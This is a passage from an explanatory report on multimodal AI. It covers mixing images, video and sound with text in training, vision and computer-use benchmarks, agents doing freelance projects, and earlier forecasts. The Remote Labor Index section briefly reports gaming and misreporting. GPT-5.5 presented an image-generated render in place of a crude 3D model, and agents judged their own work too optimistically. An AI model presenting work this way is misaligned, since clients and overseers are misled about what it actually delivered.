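| One frame a second, at 196 tokens | 11,760 | 185 trillion |
| One frame a second, at 1,024 tokens | 61,440 | 969 trillion |

A year of YouTube is therefore equivalent to either 1% of the usable stock of text or three times that stock. In August 2024 Epoch suggested that images, sound and video could plausibly triple the data available for training, which seems a sensible middle figure. We need experiments to find out how useful a token of video is to a model, because token counts don't measure that.

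### Adding pictures and video to text

The cleanest experiments train similar models from scratch and change only the data. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a baseline on 520 billion tokens of text. They trained other models on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of raw video, captioned pictures, or a mixture that also included videos labelled with actions. The models learned to predict text token by token and pictures by flow matching. Their image encoder had already been trained on captioned pictures, so only the main network was trained from scratch.

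The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On ordinary web text, the model also trained on video did slightly better than the text-only baseline, and the model also trained on captioned pictures did worst. On a collection of notes less like the training text, every mixture did a little worse than text alone.

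Tong and colleagues blame the captions, which differ from normal prose. They compared three sources of captions and found that the ones least like the main training text did the most damage. Three sources is a small sample, but the explanation fits the video result, since raw video adds pictures without unusual text.

When the researchers held the amount of visual data fixed and added text, the models got steadily better at generating images. This may be partly because the usual tests of image generation start from a written description, so a model that understands the description better has an advantage.

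Models trained on a mix of data also did better than a model trained on a single task. One model trained on 100 billion tokens of questions about pictures. Models that trained on 20 billion tokens of those questions and 80 billion tokens of either video, captioned pictures or plain text all did better. The same pattern held for predicting what a robot would see after moving, where video helped most. Because even plain text helped, some of the gain probably reflects the limits of training on one narrow task. But the video result supports the hope that unlabelled recordings can teach models something useful about the physical world.

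Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, tested how adding image data affects a model's performance on text. They trained each model on 250 billion tokens of text and between 0 and 75 billion tokens of image data, which included the accompanying text. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks stayed about the same. A mixed model needed 4.7% to 16.9% more total computation than a text-only model to reach the same text loss (the average error in predicting text), depending on how much image data it had.

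Adding 75 billion tokens of image data to 250 billion tokens of text takes 30% more computation, but the mixed model needed only 16.9% more than the text-only model to match it. This means it could match the text-only model with about 10% less computation spent on text. The image data was therefore of some use for predicting text, but more text would have been better.

A follow-up in October, *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the images themselves improve a model's performance on text. It trained pairs of models at six sizes. Both models in a pair received the same text in the same order, but one received the real images and the other received blank padding of the same length. Their text losses differed by only −0.095% to +0.128%, and their average scores on 15 text benchmarks were close at every size. Since the images had almost no effect on ordinary text,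 the small benefit in the earlier study probably came from the accompanying words.

The images did help the model predict text that came with a picture, and this benefit grew with scale. Removing them raised the loss on such text by 3.4% at the smallest budget and 8.1% at the largest.

### A formula for mixed data

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, ran 268 experiments with text, images and sound, and fitted one formula to the results. For a given type of data, it predicts the loss L on examples the model has not trained on:

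L = E + A / [N × e^(c(1 − h))]^α + B / [U × φ(r) × e^(Σ vₖhₖ)]^β

The formula has three parts:

- **E** is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.
- **The fraction with A** is the error from having too few parameters. N is the number of parameters and h is this type's share of the training data. If c is negative, other types of data use up some of the model's capacity, as if it had fewer parameters.
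- **The fraction with B** is the error from having too little data. U is the number of different tokens of this type, and φ(r) adjusts for passing over them r times. Each other type k has a share hₖ and a transfer coefficient vₖ. A positive coefficient means that type k helps, as if there were more data, and a negative one means that it interferes.

Repetition has its own formula:

φ(r) = 1 + R(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/R))

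One pass gives φ = 1. However many more passes follow, φ never exceeds 1 + R, so R is the most that repetition can add, measured in passes over fresh data. These are the fitted values:

| Type predicted | c | v from text | v from images | v from sound | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | −0.457 | | −0.558 | +0.146 | |
| Images | −0.846 | −0.583 | | +0.130 | 0.998 |
| Sound | −1.873 | −0.102 | −0.795 | | 1.758 |

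Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters trains on 1 trillion tokens of text and 100 billion of images, with no repetition. Here is the effect on text:

1. Images make up 100/1,100 of the data, or 0.0909.
2. The data multiplier is e^(−0.558 × 0.0909) = 0.951. The trillion tokens of text are worth about 950 billion, so the images cancel out roughly 50 billion tokens.
3. The capacity multiplier is e^(−0.457 × 0.0909) = 0.959, so for text the model behaves as if it had 9.59 billion parameters.
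4. For text, α and β are both 0.337. The data error therefore grows by a factor of 0.951^(−0.337) = 1.017 and the parameter error by 0.959^(−0.337) = 1.014.

Losing 50 billion tokens widens the gap between text loss and its floor by only about 1.5%. In the largest run that Khandelwal and colleagues used to check the formula, text loss was 2.43 and the floor was 1.91, so a 1.5% wider gap would add less than 0.01 to the loss.

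Images fare much worse in this mixture. With text making up 91% of the data, the 100 billion image tokens count as only about 59 billion, and the model has less than half its nominal capacity for them. Sound is even more sensitive to sharing. When it makes up a tenth of the data, the model handles it as if it had 19% of its parameters. Sound has little effect on the other types of data, though. The two coefficients for that effect are small and positive, but so unstable that they could easily be zero.

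The benefit of repeating images or sound in training falls quickly. A second pass over the same images is worth 63% of a pass over new ones, a third 23% and a fifth 3%. For sound, the third pass is worth 43% and the fifth 14%. This weakens the argument that data is abundant, because Epoch's estimate for text assumed that repetition would multiply the data's value by three to five, whereas repeating images can at most double it. The limit may partly reflect the type of network, since related work suggests that networks like these also stop benefiting from repeated text sooner than others do.

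Even so, repetition can be the best option when data is scarce. If a developer plans to train a model on 15 trillion tokens and considers text, images and sound equally important, the best mix under the formula is only 9.7 trillion tokens of text, 2.6 passes over 1 trillion tokens of images and 5.3 passes over 500 billion tokens of sound.

The formula predicted eight of nine losses in later test runs to within 2.6%. The exception was a text model that was then trained mostly on images and sound. Its text loss was 7.2% higher than predicted, so switching abruptly away from text can do more harm than mixing the data from the start.

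### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The formula does conflict with the other results. Tong and colleagues used equal amounts of text and other data. With the fitted coefficients, their 520 billion tokens of text should have been worth only about 393 billion, yet their model with video predicted web text slightly better than the baseline did. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

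| | How images enter | Does the model generate images? | Visual data | Effect on predicting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Vectors from a trained encoder | Yes, by flow matching | Video, captioned pictures, actions | None from video, slight harm from captions |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Codes from a fixed list | Yes, token by token | Captioned pictures | Harm |
| Wu and colleagues | Patches through one trained layer | No | Captioned pictures, illustrated documents | Almost none |

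The visual data may matter most. All the image data behind the formula was captioned pictures, half with the caption first. Captions also made text prediction worse for Tong's team, so the two studies agree on that point.

Generating images as tokens is another likely cause. As in Chameleon, picture tokens compete with words in the same network, and the models behind the formula had about 131,000 picture tokens. When Khandelwal and colleagues separated understanding images from generating them, they found that text helped with understanding, with a coefficient of +0.400, but interfered with generation, at −0.716. The models in *More Than Seeing* never generated images, so they avoided this competition.

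The networks also share their parameters differently. In a mixture-of-experts network, many layers contain alternative parts called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The networks behind the formula had 16 experts to choose from and used them in almost identical proportions for text and images. A model with 256 experts in *Beyond Language Modeling* developed separate experts for text and vision without being instructed to. In an earlier design from the same study, giving text and images their own layers lowered text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13. Interference therefore depends partly on a network's design, and developers can reduce it.

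The transfer coefficients are the weakest part of the formula. Leaving them out hardly changes its average accuracy, although the worst error rises from 2.2% to 2.6%. When the researchers left out the largest model and fitted the formula again, the effect of images on text shrank from −0.558 to −0.277 and the capacity penalty grew, so the "50 billion tokens" in the worked case could as easily be 25 billion. The experiments show that adding images makes this type of network worse at text, but they don't establish precisely whether the harm comes through data or capacity.

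All of these effects on text are small. A developer who wants a model that can process images can therefore add them to the training data without doing much damage. The results are less encouraging for the forecasts, because a developer who has run out of text needs data that improves the model's other abilities.

### Does learning to draw help a model see?

People often learn to look more carefully by drawing, and some researchers hope that training models to generate images will similarly improve their understanding of images. *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,000 questions about pictures, covering geometry, physics, mazes, charts, optical illusions and more. It compared models that can both understand and generate images with base models that can only understand them.

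Seventeen of the image-generating models answered the questions directly, and 13 of them scored below their base model. MammothModa2 had the largest drop, scoring 30.0% against its base model's 37.8%. Four other models kept their original understanding network unchanged, so they were tested only on answering after drawing a picture, and all four also scored lower.

The comparison has two flaws. Where no exact base model existed, the researchers used the closest match, and they seem to have done this for all four models that improved. Bagel, for instance, was built from a text-only model but is compared with LLaVA-OneVision, a vision model. Also, two of the models that did worse, JavisGPT and TokenFlow-XL, have identical scores in all seven categories, so one of those rows is probably a copying error. Neither flaw looks large enough to reverse the overall result.

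Spatial questions were the main exception. Ten of the 17 models beat their base model on these, compared with four overall. Drawing first also helped some models with puzzles that take several steps. Bagel solved 28% of mazes when it drew its progress and 2% when it didn't. But Ovis-U1 dropped from 13% to almost zero, apparently because it relied on a wrong drawing. Six of the seven models tested both ways did worse overall when they drew first.

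Image generators may learn useful information that the models containing them don't use. The models in *UniG2U-Bench* were not specifically trained to use what their image generators had learned. *What Generation Knows* (Ru, Lian and colleagues, 2026) compared the representations that six models use for generating images with those they use for understanding them. It tested them on 2,084 pairs of pictures, each pair with one small difference, such as an object's colour or position. The representations used for generation responded more strongly to the differences in every model and for every kind of change.

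The researchers then added a component that lets the understanding side look up details from the generating side. After further training, this raised scores by 3.56 to 5.98 percentage points on average, compared with ordinary training on the same data. Some of the gain could come from the extra component itself. Still, the result suggests that models store usable details when they learn to draw, but that current models mostly fail to use them.

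### Do all models converge on the same picture of the world?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT, makes a more ambitious argument for mixing data. It proposes that as models improve, their learned representations become more alike, even if one model trains on text and another on pictures. Both types of data come from the same world, so the best way to predict either may be to represent what caused it. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

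To test this, they took about a thousand pictures with captions. For each picture, a vision model found the ten most similar pictures, and a language model found the ten captions most similar to its caption. The score was the share of neighbours that appeared in both lists. For example, a picture of a lighthouse would score highly if the vision model, using only pixels, and the language model, using only words, both matched it with the same harbours and cliffs. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores when paired with vision models.

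If the hypothesis is right, pictures should help train language models and text should help train vision models, because both provide evidence about the same underlying representation. This would make the shortage of text much less serious.

However, the highest score was only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance alone would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real but far from a shared representation. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a genuine difference. They also acknowledged that some information exists in only one form, since a photograph can't express a belief in free speech and a description of a solar eclipse leaves out much of what a person sees.

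Later critics questioned the measurements. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. After they corrected for this, the models still had similar sets of close neighbours for each item, but most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of their representations disappeared. The same year, Sophia Koepke and colleagues repeated the neighbour test with far more pictures. The overlap between the models' neighbours fell sharply when there were millions of candidates, which suggests that the models share broad categories more than fine detail. For example, a vision model and a language model may both group lighthouses together but differ in which two lighthouses they place closest.

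The controlled experiments test the practical claim more directly, and so far they support only half of it. Training on text helps models with pictures, but in *More Than Seeing*, training on real pictures did not change how well models predicted ordinary text at any size up to 3 billion active parameters. The hypothesis could still be true if the models had already learned from text most of what the two types of data share, but then pictures would be a poor substitute for more text.

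### Can text alone teach enough about the physical world?

Some researchers think that pictures and physical experience are essential, whether or not they improve language scores. In a 2020 paper, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable and learns to imitate the messages between two people. It can keep up a casual conversation, but when one of the people is attacked by a bear and asks how to build a weapon from sticks, the octopus doesn't know what the words refer to. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning.

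Yann LeCun, a co-author of *Beyond Language Modeling*, made a more numerical argument in 2024, estimating that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data by eye as there is in the text used to train a large language model. He assumed 16,000 waking hours and 2 million optic nerve fibres carrying about 10 bytes a second each, which gives roughly 10¹⁵ bytes. The estimate is sensitive to these assumptions. With LeCun's later figures of 1 byte a second and a larger body of text, the two amounts are about equal. Much of what reaches the eye is also repetitive, so bytes are a poor measure of what a child learns from it.

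A 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* offers evidence that adding other types of data helps. Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words. The models' ratings were close to people's for abstract qualities such as emotion, less close for the senses, and furthest away for movement, such as which parts of the body people use with an object. Models also trained on images came closer to people's ratings for qualities related to vision. This fits the idea that text leaves out things that nobody needs to write down.

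But text contains more about the physical world than the octopus story suggests. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used a simple linear formula to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the internal representations of Llama 2, a model trained on text. The formula explained about 91% of the variation. In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues had language models write programs that draw objects and scenes. They trained a vision model on the resulting pictures, without using any photographs, and it learned features useful for recognising what real photographs show.

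*More Than Seeing* has some of the most direct evidence, which both sides can cite. Wu and colleagues gave their models spatial problems entirely in words, such as following a route or planning how to stack blocks. Without images, accuracy rose from 15.1% for the smallest model to 39.9% for the largest. With images, the largest model reached 44.3%. Text and scale therefore accounted for most of the improvement, but adding images to the same text raised accuracy by another 4.4 percentage points.

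That extra benefit was uneven. The largest model gained most in planning, navigation and keeping track of where things are. With images, it solved 27.6% of block-stacking problems, compared with 21.0% without them. On geometry and physical common sense, the average benefit during training was close to zero. The overall gain ranged from roughly nothing to 4.4 points across models, and each comparison used only one pair of training runs. The size of the transfer is therefore uncertain, but it is probably real, since the July study also found an advantage in mazes and maps described in words.

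Much of the disagreement is about whether the missing knowledge is absent from text or just rare in it. If it is rare, a larger model with more text may eventually learn it, and pictures are mainly a quicker way to teach it. If it is absent, as the finding about movement suggests for some bodily skills, no amount of text will be enough. Pictures may not be enough for those skills either, because a photograph of someone opening a jar doesn't record how hard they gripped it. Neither study by Wu and colleagues compared the images with extra text that required the same resources, which would be the fairest test of whether pictures can make up for a shortage of text.

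## Where do models accept a type of data but handle it badly?

The leading models of late 2026 accept pictures and can operate a computer, but they still fail at parts of both that most people find easy. They miscount objects, misjudge positions and lose track of long tasks. Their finished designs, animations and recordings have improved faster. A year earlier, agents almost never produced work that a paying client would accept, but the best one now does so in about two projects out of five.

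### Easy questions about pictures

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 544 questions that are easy for people but that models sometimes get wrong. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them (four). In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign (green, yellow, white, blue, blue). Others use only words, such as familiar riddles with one key condition changed so that the usual answer is wrong.

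The questions come in 136 groups of four, and each group tests one skill. The neon sign's group also asks about the colours of second letters, vowels and second consonants in other pictures. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers then calculated the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six would all be correct. If c of the six are correct, that chance is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

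C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. If five of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four picked at random are all correct is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or one third. A group's score is the product of the chances for its four questions, so one mistake in 24 answers cuts it from 1 to one third.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% on this stricter score. If mistakes fell at random, a model with their average accuracy would get all 16 answers right about 60% of the time, so the mistakes must cluster on particular questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, 92.4%. It was also consistent across four tries, answering 97.9% of questions correctly at least once and 97.5% correctly every time.

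Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. Part of that share reflects the mix of questions, 58% of which came with a picture, but models still got picture questions wrong at least about twice as often as the others. Models misjudged positions, directions or paths in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in another 23%. More than half of the counting errors were near misses. An AI model assigned these causes, and a second one agreed with it in 84% of cases.

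The exam is weaker evidence about how models compare with people. Four people tried the first question in each group without tools, and Kelly and colleagues kept the group only if at least three answered correctly. Even on the remaining questions, people were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' score on a single try. Nobody tested whether people are consistent, but a person who erred at random on 9% of questions would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. The researchers also chose questions that earlier models had failed, so the models' error rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

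*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 questions about pictures, such as how many tangled loops or separate regions a picture contains. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, got 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. No model answered any of the tangled-loop questions correctly, though the people got all of them right.

Those results date from July, and later models are probably better. On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-5.5's strict score was 51.7%, about 41 points below GPT-6.2 Astra's. But an improvement on mugs and neon signs may not carry over to tangled loops.

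### Why more reasoning helps less with pictures

Most current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can choose how much. These are strict scores from *Humanity's First Exam* with little reasoning and with the most tested:

| Model | Maths and symbols, little | Maths and symbols, most | Vision, little | Vision, most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
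| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% | 97.5% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5% | 93.3% | 62.1% | 47.9% |

With little reasoning, Astra and Carbon did better on vision than on maths and symbols. Extra reasoning nearly eliminated their mistakes with symbols but barely changed Carbon's vision score. Hydrogen's vision score fell, although some of that drop could be chance because there were only 51 groups of vision questions. Across all 18 models, extra reasoning added an average of 28.5 points for following strict written constraints and 1.9 points for counting objects.

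The likely reason is that reasoning can correct a slip in a procedure but not a misreading of the input. A model reversing a string of letters has the exact letters available throughout, so it can write out each step and check it. When it counts the mugs, it works from vectors that describe patches of the picture. If those vectors don't separate two overlapping mugs, the model can reason for longer and still count them as one. Partly hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16% of the failures.

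Kelly and colleagues also gave the models no tools. Outside the exam, a model can often run code to crop and enlarge part of a picture, which gives it new information that further reasoning would not.

### Designs, animations and sound that a client would accept

A task such as making an animation has no single correct answer, so researchers need another way to judge the output. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on freelance platforms. Each project includes a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

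An AI agent gets the brief and the input files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The majority decides, and evaluators agreed 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

| Results from | Best agent | Projects accepted |
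|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the November figure from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Together they show a rise from 6 to about 99 of 240 projects.

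Better models account for only part of the improvement. For the July tests, the agents had up to 24 hours per project, a graphics chip when they needed one and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The Center for AI Safety found that this helped because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work.

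Mazeika and colleagues classified the early failures by fault rather than file type. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36%, corrupted or unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies between files in 15%. Some work had several faults. One agent delivered an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one, and another produced 3D views of a house that didn't match each other.

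The agents' few successes were mostly in sound, still images, written reports and code for interactive charts. They could separate a singer from the accompaniment, make sound effects for a retro game and design a logo. They did badly in architecture and game development, where a worker has to inspect the result from several angles or play it. The type of data therefore seems to matter less than whether the agent can check its own work.

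For a bathroom design in the July tests, for example, GPT-5.5 supplied a convincing picture of the room, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D file. An automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%.

Skill with elementary picture questions is also a poor guide to this kind of work. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% on the vision part of *Humanity's First Exam* and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%, but in Anthropic's results, Fable's work was acceptable about twice as often as Astra's.

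### Different answers in words and pictures

Some models can answer a question either in words or with a picture. For *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 646 questions that allow both. For example, a model shown three ducks and two other birds might have to swap the numbers, either by writing "two ducks and three birds" or by drawing them.

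These are the results for Bagel:

| Type of question | Right in words | Right in a picture | Right in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 88.2% | 58.5% | 52.2% |
| Following instructions | 59.2% | 75.7% | 46.4% |
| Numbers of objects | 17.0% | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| Reasoning | 35.7% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

On the instruction-following questions, Bagel gave both a correct answer in words and a correct picture 46.4% of the time. That is close to the 44.8% (0.592 × 0.757) expected if the two abilities were unrelated. If the same knowledge produced both answers, the figure could be as high as 59.2%.

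Wang and colleagues also taught models new facts, or corrected old ones, through only one kind of output. The other kind of output often didn't change, so a model could state the new fact in words and still draw the old one.

One possible explanation is that the models can work out the answer but draw badly. *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,164 questions from ordinary text benchmarks. The models first answered in text, and in a second test they answered by producing a picture with the answer written in it. In a third test, they received the correct answer and only had to write it in a picture.

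The models answered well in text and copied given answers into pictures well, but they scored much lower when they had to work out an answer and put it in a picture. Skill at copying hardly predicted success at that last task, so poor drawing can't be the main cause. Both studies appeared in February 2026 and mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025, so newer designs may have reduced this weakness.

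### Operating computers and robots

Models can complete most short computer tasks. OSWorld-Verified tests agents on tasks in ordinary desktop programs that typically take a person about two minutes. Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%, according to a table in R&D World (2026).

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaced these with 108 jobs that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, and tracing orders through email and bank records. It also has to react to a new message that changes the task, and notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the jobs, compared with 83.5% of the short ones. It earned 54.8% of the available partial credit, so it often did much of a job but missed something essential.

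Agents failed because they forgot conditions from the instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They rarely failed because they misread the screen or clicked in the wrong place. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. These scores are from June, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

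Robots have more basic difficulties, because every home has different furniture and objects. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence tested π0.5, a predecessor of its π0.7 model, in homes that weren't in its training data. The robot could tidy a kitchen or a bedroom, but it often made mistakes. The model performed better when trained on more homes, and with about 100 it did nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes. That result is encouraging for adapting to new rooms, but it doesn't mean the robot is as reliable there as a person.

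METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares their performance on different kinds of task using a "time horizon", which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In July 2025, METR estimated that the horizon was roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, maths contests and science questions. The horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen.

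The horizons in both groups were growing at similar rates, doubling every few months. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer control was about two years behind. Tesla's driving software was improving much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

The two OSWorld tests suggest that by June 2026 the horizon for computer control was between two minutes and 1.6 hours. That range fits METR's trend but is too wide to test it. The measure also works poorly across mixed types of work. On the Remote Labor Index, agents were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. The Center for AI Safety notes that transcribing music is quick for a skilled person but beyond current models, while models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

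### Is the cause the data, the encoding or the tests?

A shortage of data is the most convincing explanation in the case of robots. Nobody has an internet's worth of recorded movements, and the robot model π0.5 improved as the number of homes in its training data grew. Pictures are plentiful, but few captions record exactly how many objects a picture contains or where each one is. In 2023 Roni Paiss and colleagues at Google gave the image encoder CLIP extra training on pictures whose captions stated the correct number of objects, and its counting improved considerably. The encoder's design hadn't changed, so at least part of its weakness at counting came from the data.

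There is also good evidence that encoders lose detail. In 2024 Shengbang Tong and colleagues looked for pairs of pictures that differed visibly but were represented almost identically by CLIP. They then asked multimodal models about the differences. People answered correctly for 95.7% of the pairs, while GPT-4V, then a leading model, did so for 38.7%. The many near misses in *Humanity's First Exam* also fit this explanation, since a representation that lacks detail might be enough to tell that a ring holds about seven keys, but not whether it holds six or seven.

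But lost detail can't explain every failure. In 2025 Stephanie Fu and colleagues tested vision-language models on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between pictures. The models did much worse than simple methods that used the output of the models' image encoders directly. The encoders had kept the information, but the language models failed to use it. The results of Wang and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues suggest a similar failure for outputs, because the models could express the right answer in words but not in a picture. Interference between types of data during training may also contribute, though its measured effects on text are small.

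Guessing from text also explains why models seemed competent with pictures before they were. In 2024 Lin Chen and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Pro the questions from MMMU, a widely used test of college-level questions with pictures, but left out the pictures. The model still got 42.9% right. A model can often eliminate wrong options or recall a similar question, so it may score high on such a test while making little use of the pictures.

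The same habit causes errors when a picture differs from the usual version of its subject. In 2025 An Vo and colleagues altered familiar images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count. The models averaged about 17% accuracy, mostly because they gave the usual number. In *Humanity's First Exam*, however, answering the familiar version of a question or accepting a false premise accounted for only 8% of wrong answers. Most errors in the newest models therefore seem to come from misreading the picture, not from ignoring it.

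## What have forecasters inferred from inputs and outputs, and were they right?

Many forecasts about AI start from what models can take in and produce. Some forecasters extend the trend to predict which data developers will train on next. Others pick a single task, such as drawing a detailed scene, and predict when a model will be able to do it. Economists match types of data to the tasks in people's jobs. All of them assume that once models can process a type of data, they will become able to do the tasks that depend on it. By December 2026 this assumption had held up fairly well for text and pictures and badly for handling objects. The biggest surprise was in mathematics, where progress needed no new type of data.

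### Extending the trend to new data

In June 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described GPT2030, his best guess at what a large language model would be like in 2030. He based it mainly on extrapolating from how fast models had been improving. He expected developers to train it on text and images, and possibly also on molecular structures, network traffic, astronomical images and brain scans.

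His first premise was that combining language with unfamiliar data would be useful. A biologist would value a model that could take in a protein, explain it and edit it on request, and an engineer would value one that could do the same with design files. He therefore expected developers to train models on data from every major economic sector. His second premise was that text was running out, so developers would look for other large datasets. Astronomy would soon produce exabytes of data a day (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and genomics already produced about a tenth of an exabyte.

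He inferred from this that future models would have abilities nobody would guess from their general level. GPT2030 might understand stars and genes much better than people do, yet struggle with basic physical tasks. He also argued that people are hard to match at seeing and moving because they evolved to do both, whereas they did not evolve to prove theorems. By the time models matched people at recognising what happens in a video, they would probably be far better than people at mathematics and programming.

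| Forecast | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| General models train on molecules and proteins | Happened, at least in Intern-S1 |
| General models train on brain scans | Partly, since Intern-S1 takes in recordings of brain activity |
| General models train on astronomical images | Mostly specialist models so far, such as AION-1 |
| General models train on network traffic | No well-documented case |
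| Mathematics outruns video recognition | Happened |
| A general model understands stars and genes better than people do | Too early to judge |
| A general model can assemble a model Ferrari in 2030 (40% likely) | Not due until 2030 |

Leading companies rarely publish their training data, so the first four rows may understate what has happened. Still, the premises explain less than Steinhardt expected. Pairing language with proteins or DNA is useful, but a general model can also get the benefit by calling a specialist model as a tool. There is plenty of other data to make up for the shortage of text, but from 2024 the leading companies increasingly improved their models by having them attempt problems whose answers a program can check. This produces new training material without a new type of data.

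AI reached a milestone in mathematics earlier than forecast. Steinhardt cited the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2028. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude, guided by the mathematician Levent Alpöge, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Yet the newest models continue to miscount objects in still pictures.

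But proofs are text, so data on stars, genes and brain scans had little to do with this. Another part of Steinhardt's argument explains it better. He wrote that AI would most affect work that needs no slow experiments and produces results a computer can check. He gave mathematics as the clearest example.

He gave a 40% chance that a general-purpose model could assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari by itself. General models can now steer robot arms, but they often fail to grasp things, and assembling a kit of small parts takes many successful grasps. Whether or not a model succeeds by 2030, that single outcome will be weak evidence of whether 40% was a good estimate.

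### A bet about five pictures

A forecast about a single task is easier to score. When OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in 2022, it could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. The blogger Scott Alexander and a commenter named Vitor bet $100 on how hard such errors would be to fix. Alexander thought a slightly better language model would fix most of them. Vitor argued that they came from the lack of an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem might be as hard as building general intelligence.

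Alexander (2025) sets out the terms of the bet in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025, the best available image model would get five prompts, including the fox, "a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert" and a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The model would draw each scene ten times. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

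| Date | Model | Scenes right, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 (Alexander counted 3) |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

Alexander declared victory after three months, but his readers objected. Edwin Chen, who ran a data-labelling company, had his staff grade the pictures, and they found only the cat in a top hat acceptable. One llama had something on its tail that looked more like a globe than a bell. Chen's team also graded the January 2024 pictures. Alexander scored the December 2024 pictures himself, and *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave the same model 4 out of 5. The agreed judge, the writer Gwern Branwen, confirmed the final result.

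Alexander won the bet, but his original forecast was too optimistic. In 2022 he expected such problems to disappear within a few months of research, but a clear win took three years. Other forecasters were too optimistic as well. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows that the community gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023, but none did.

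The rules were also lenient. A model that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would probably have won. Its chance of at least one success in ten tries would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and its chance of succeeding on at least three of the five prompts would be about 77%. Alexander reports that GPT-4o did much better, drawing all five scenes correctly on the first try.

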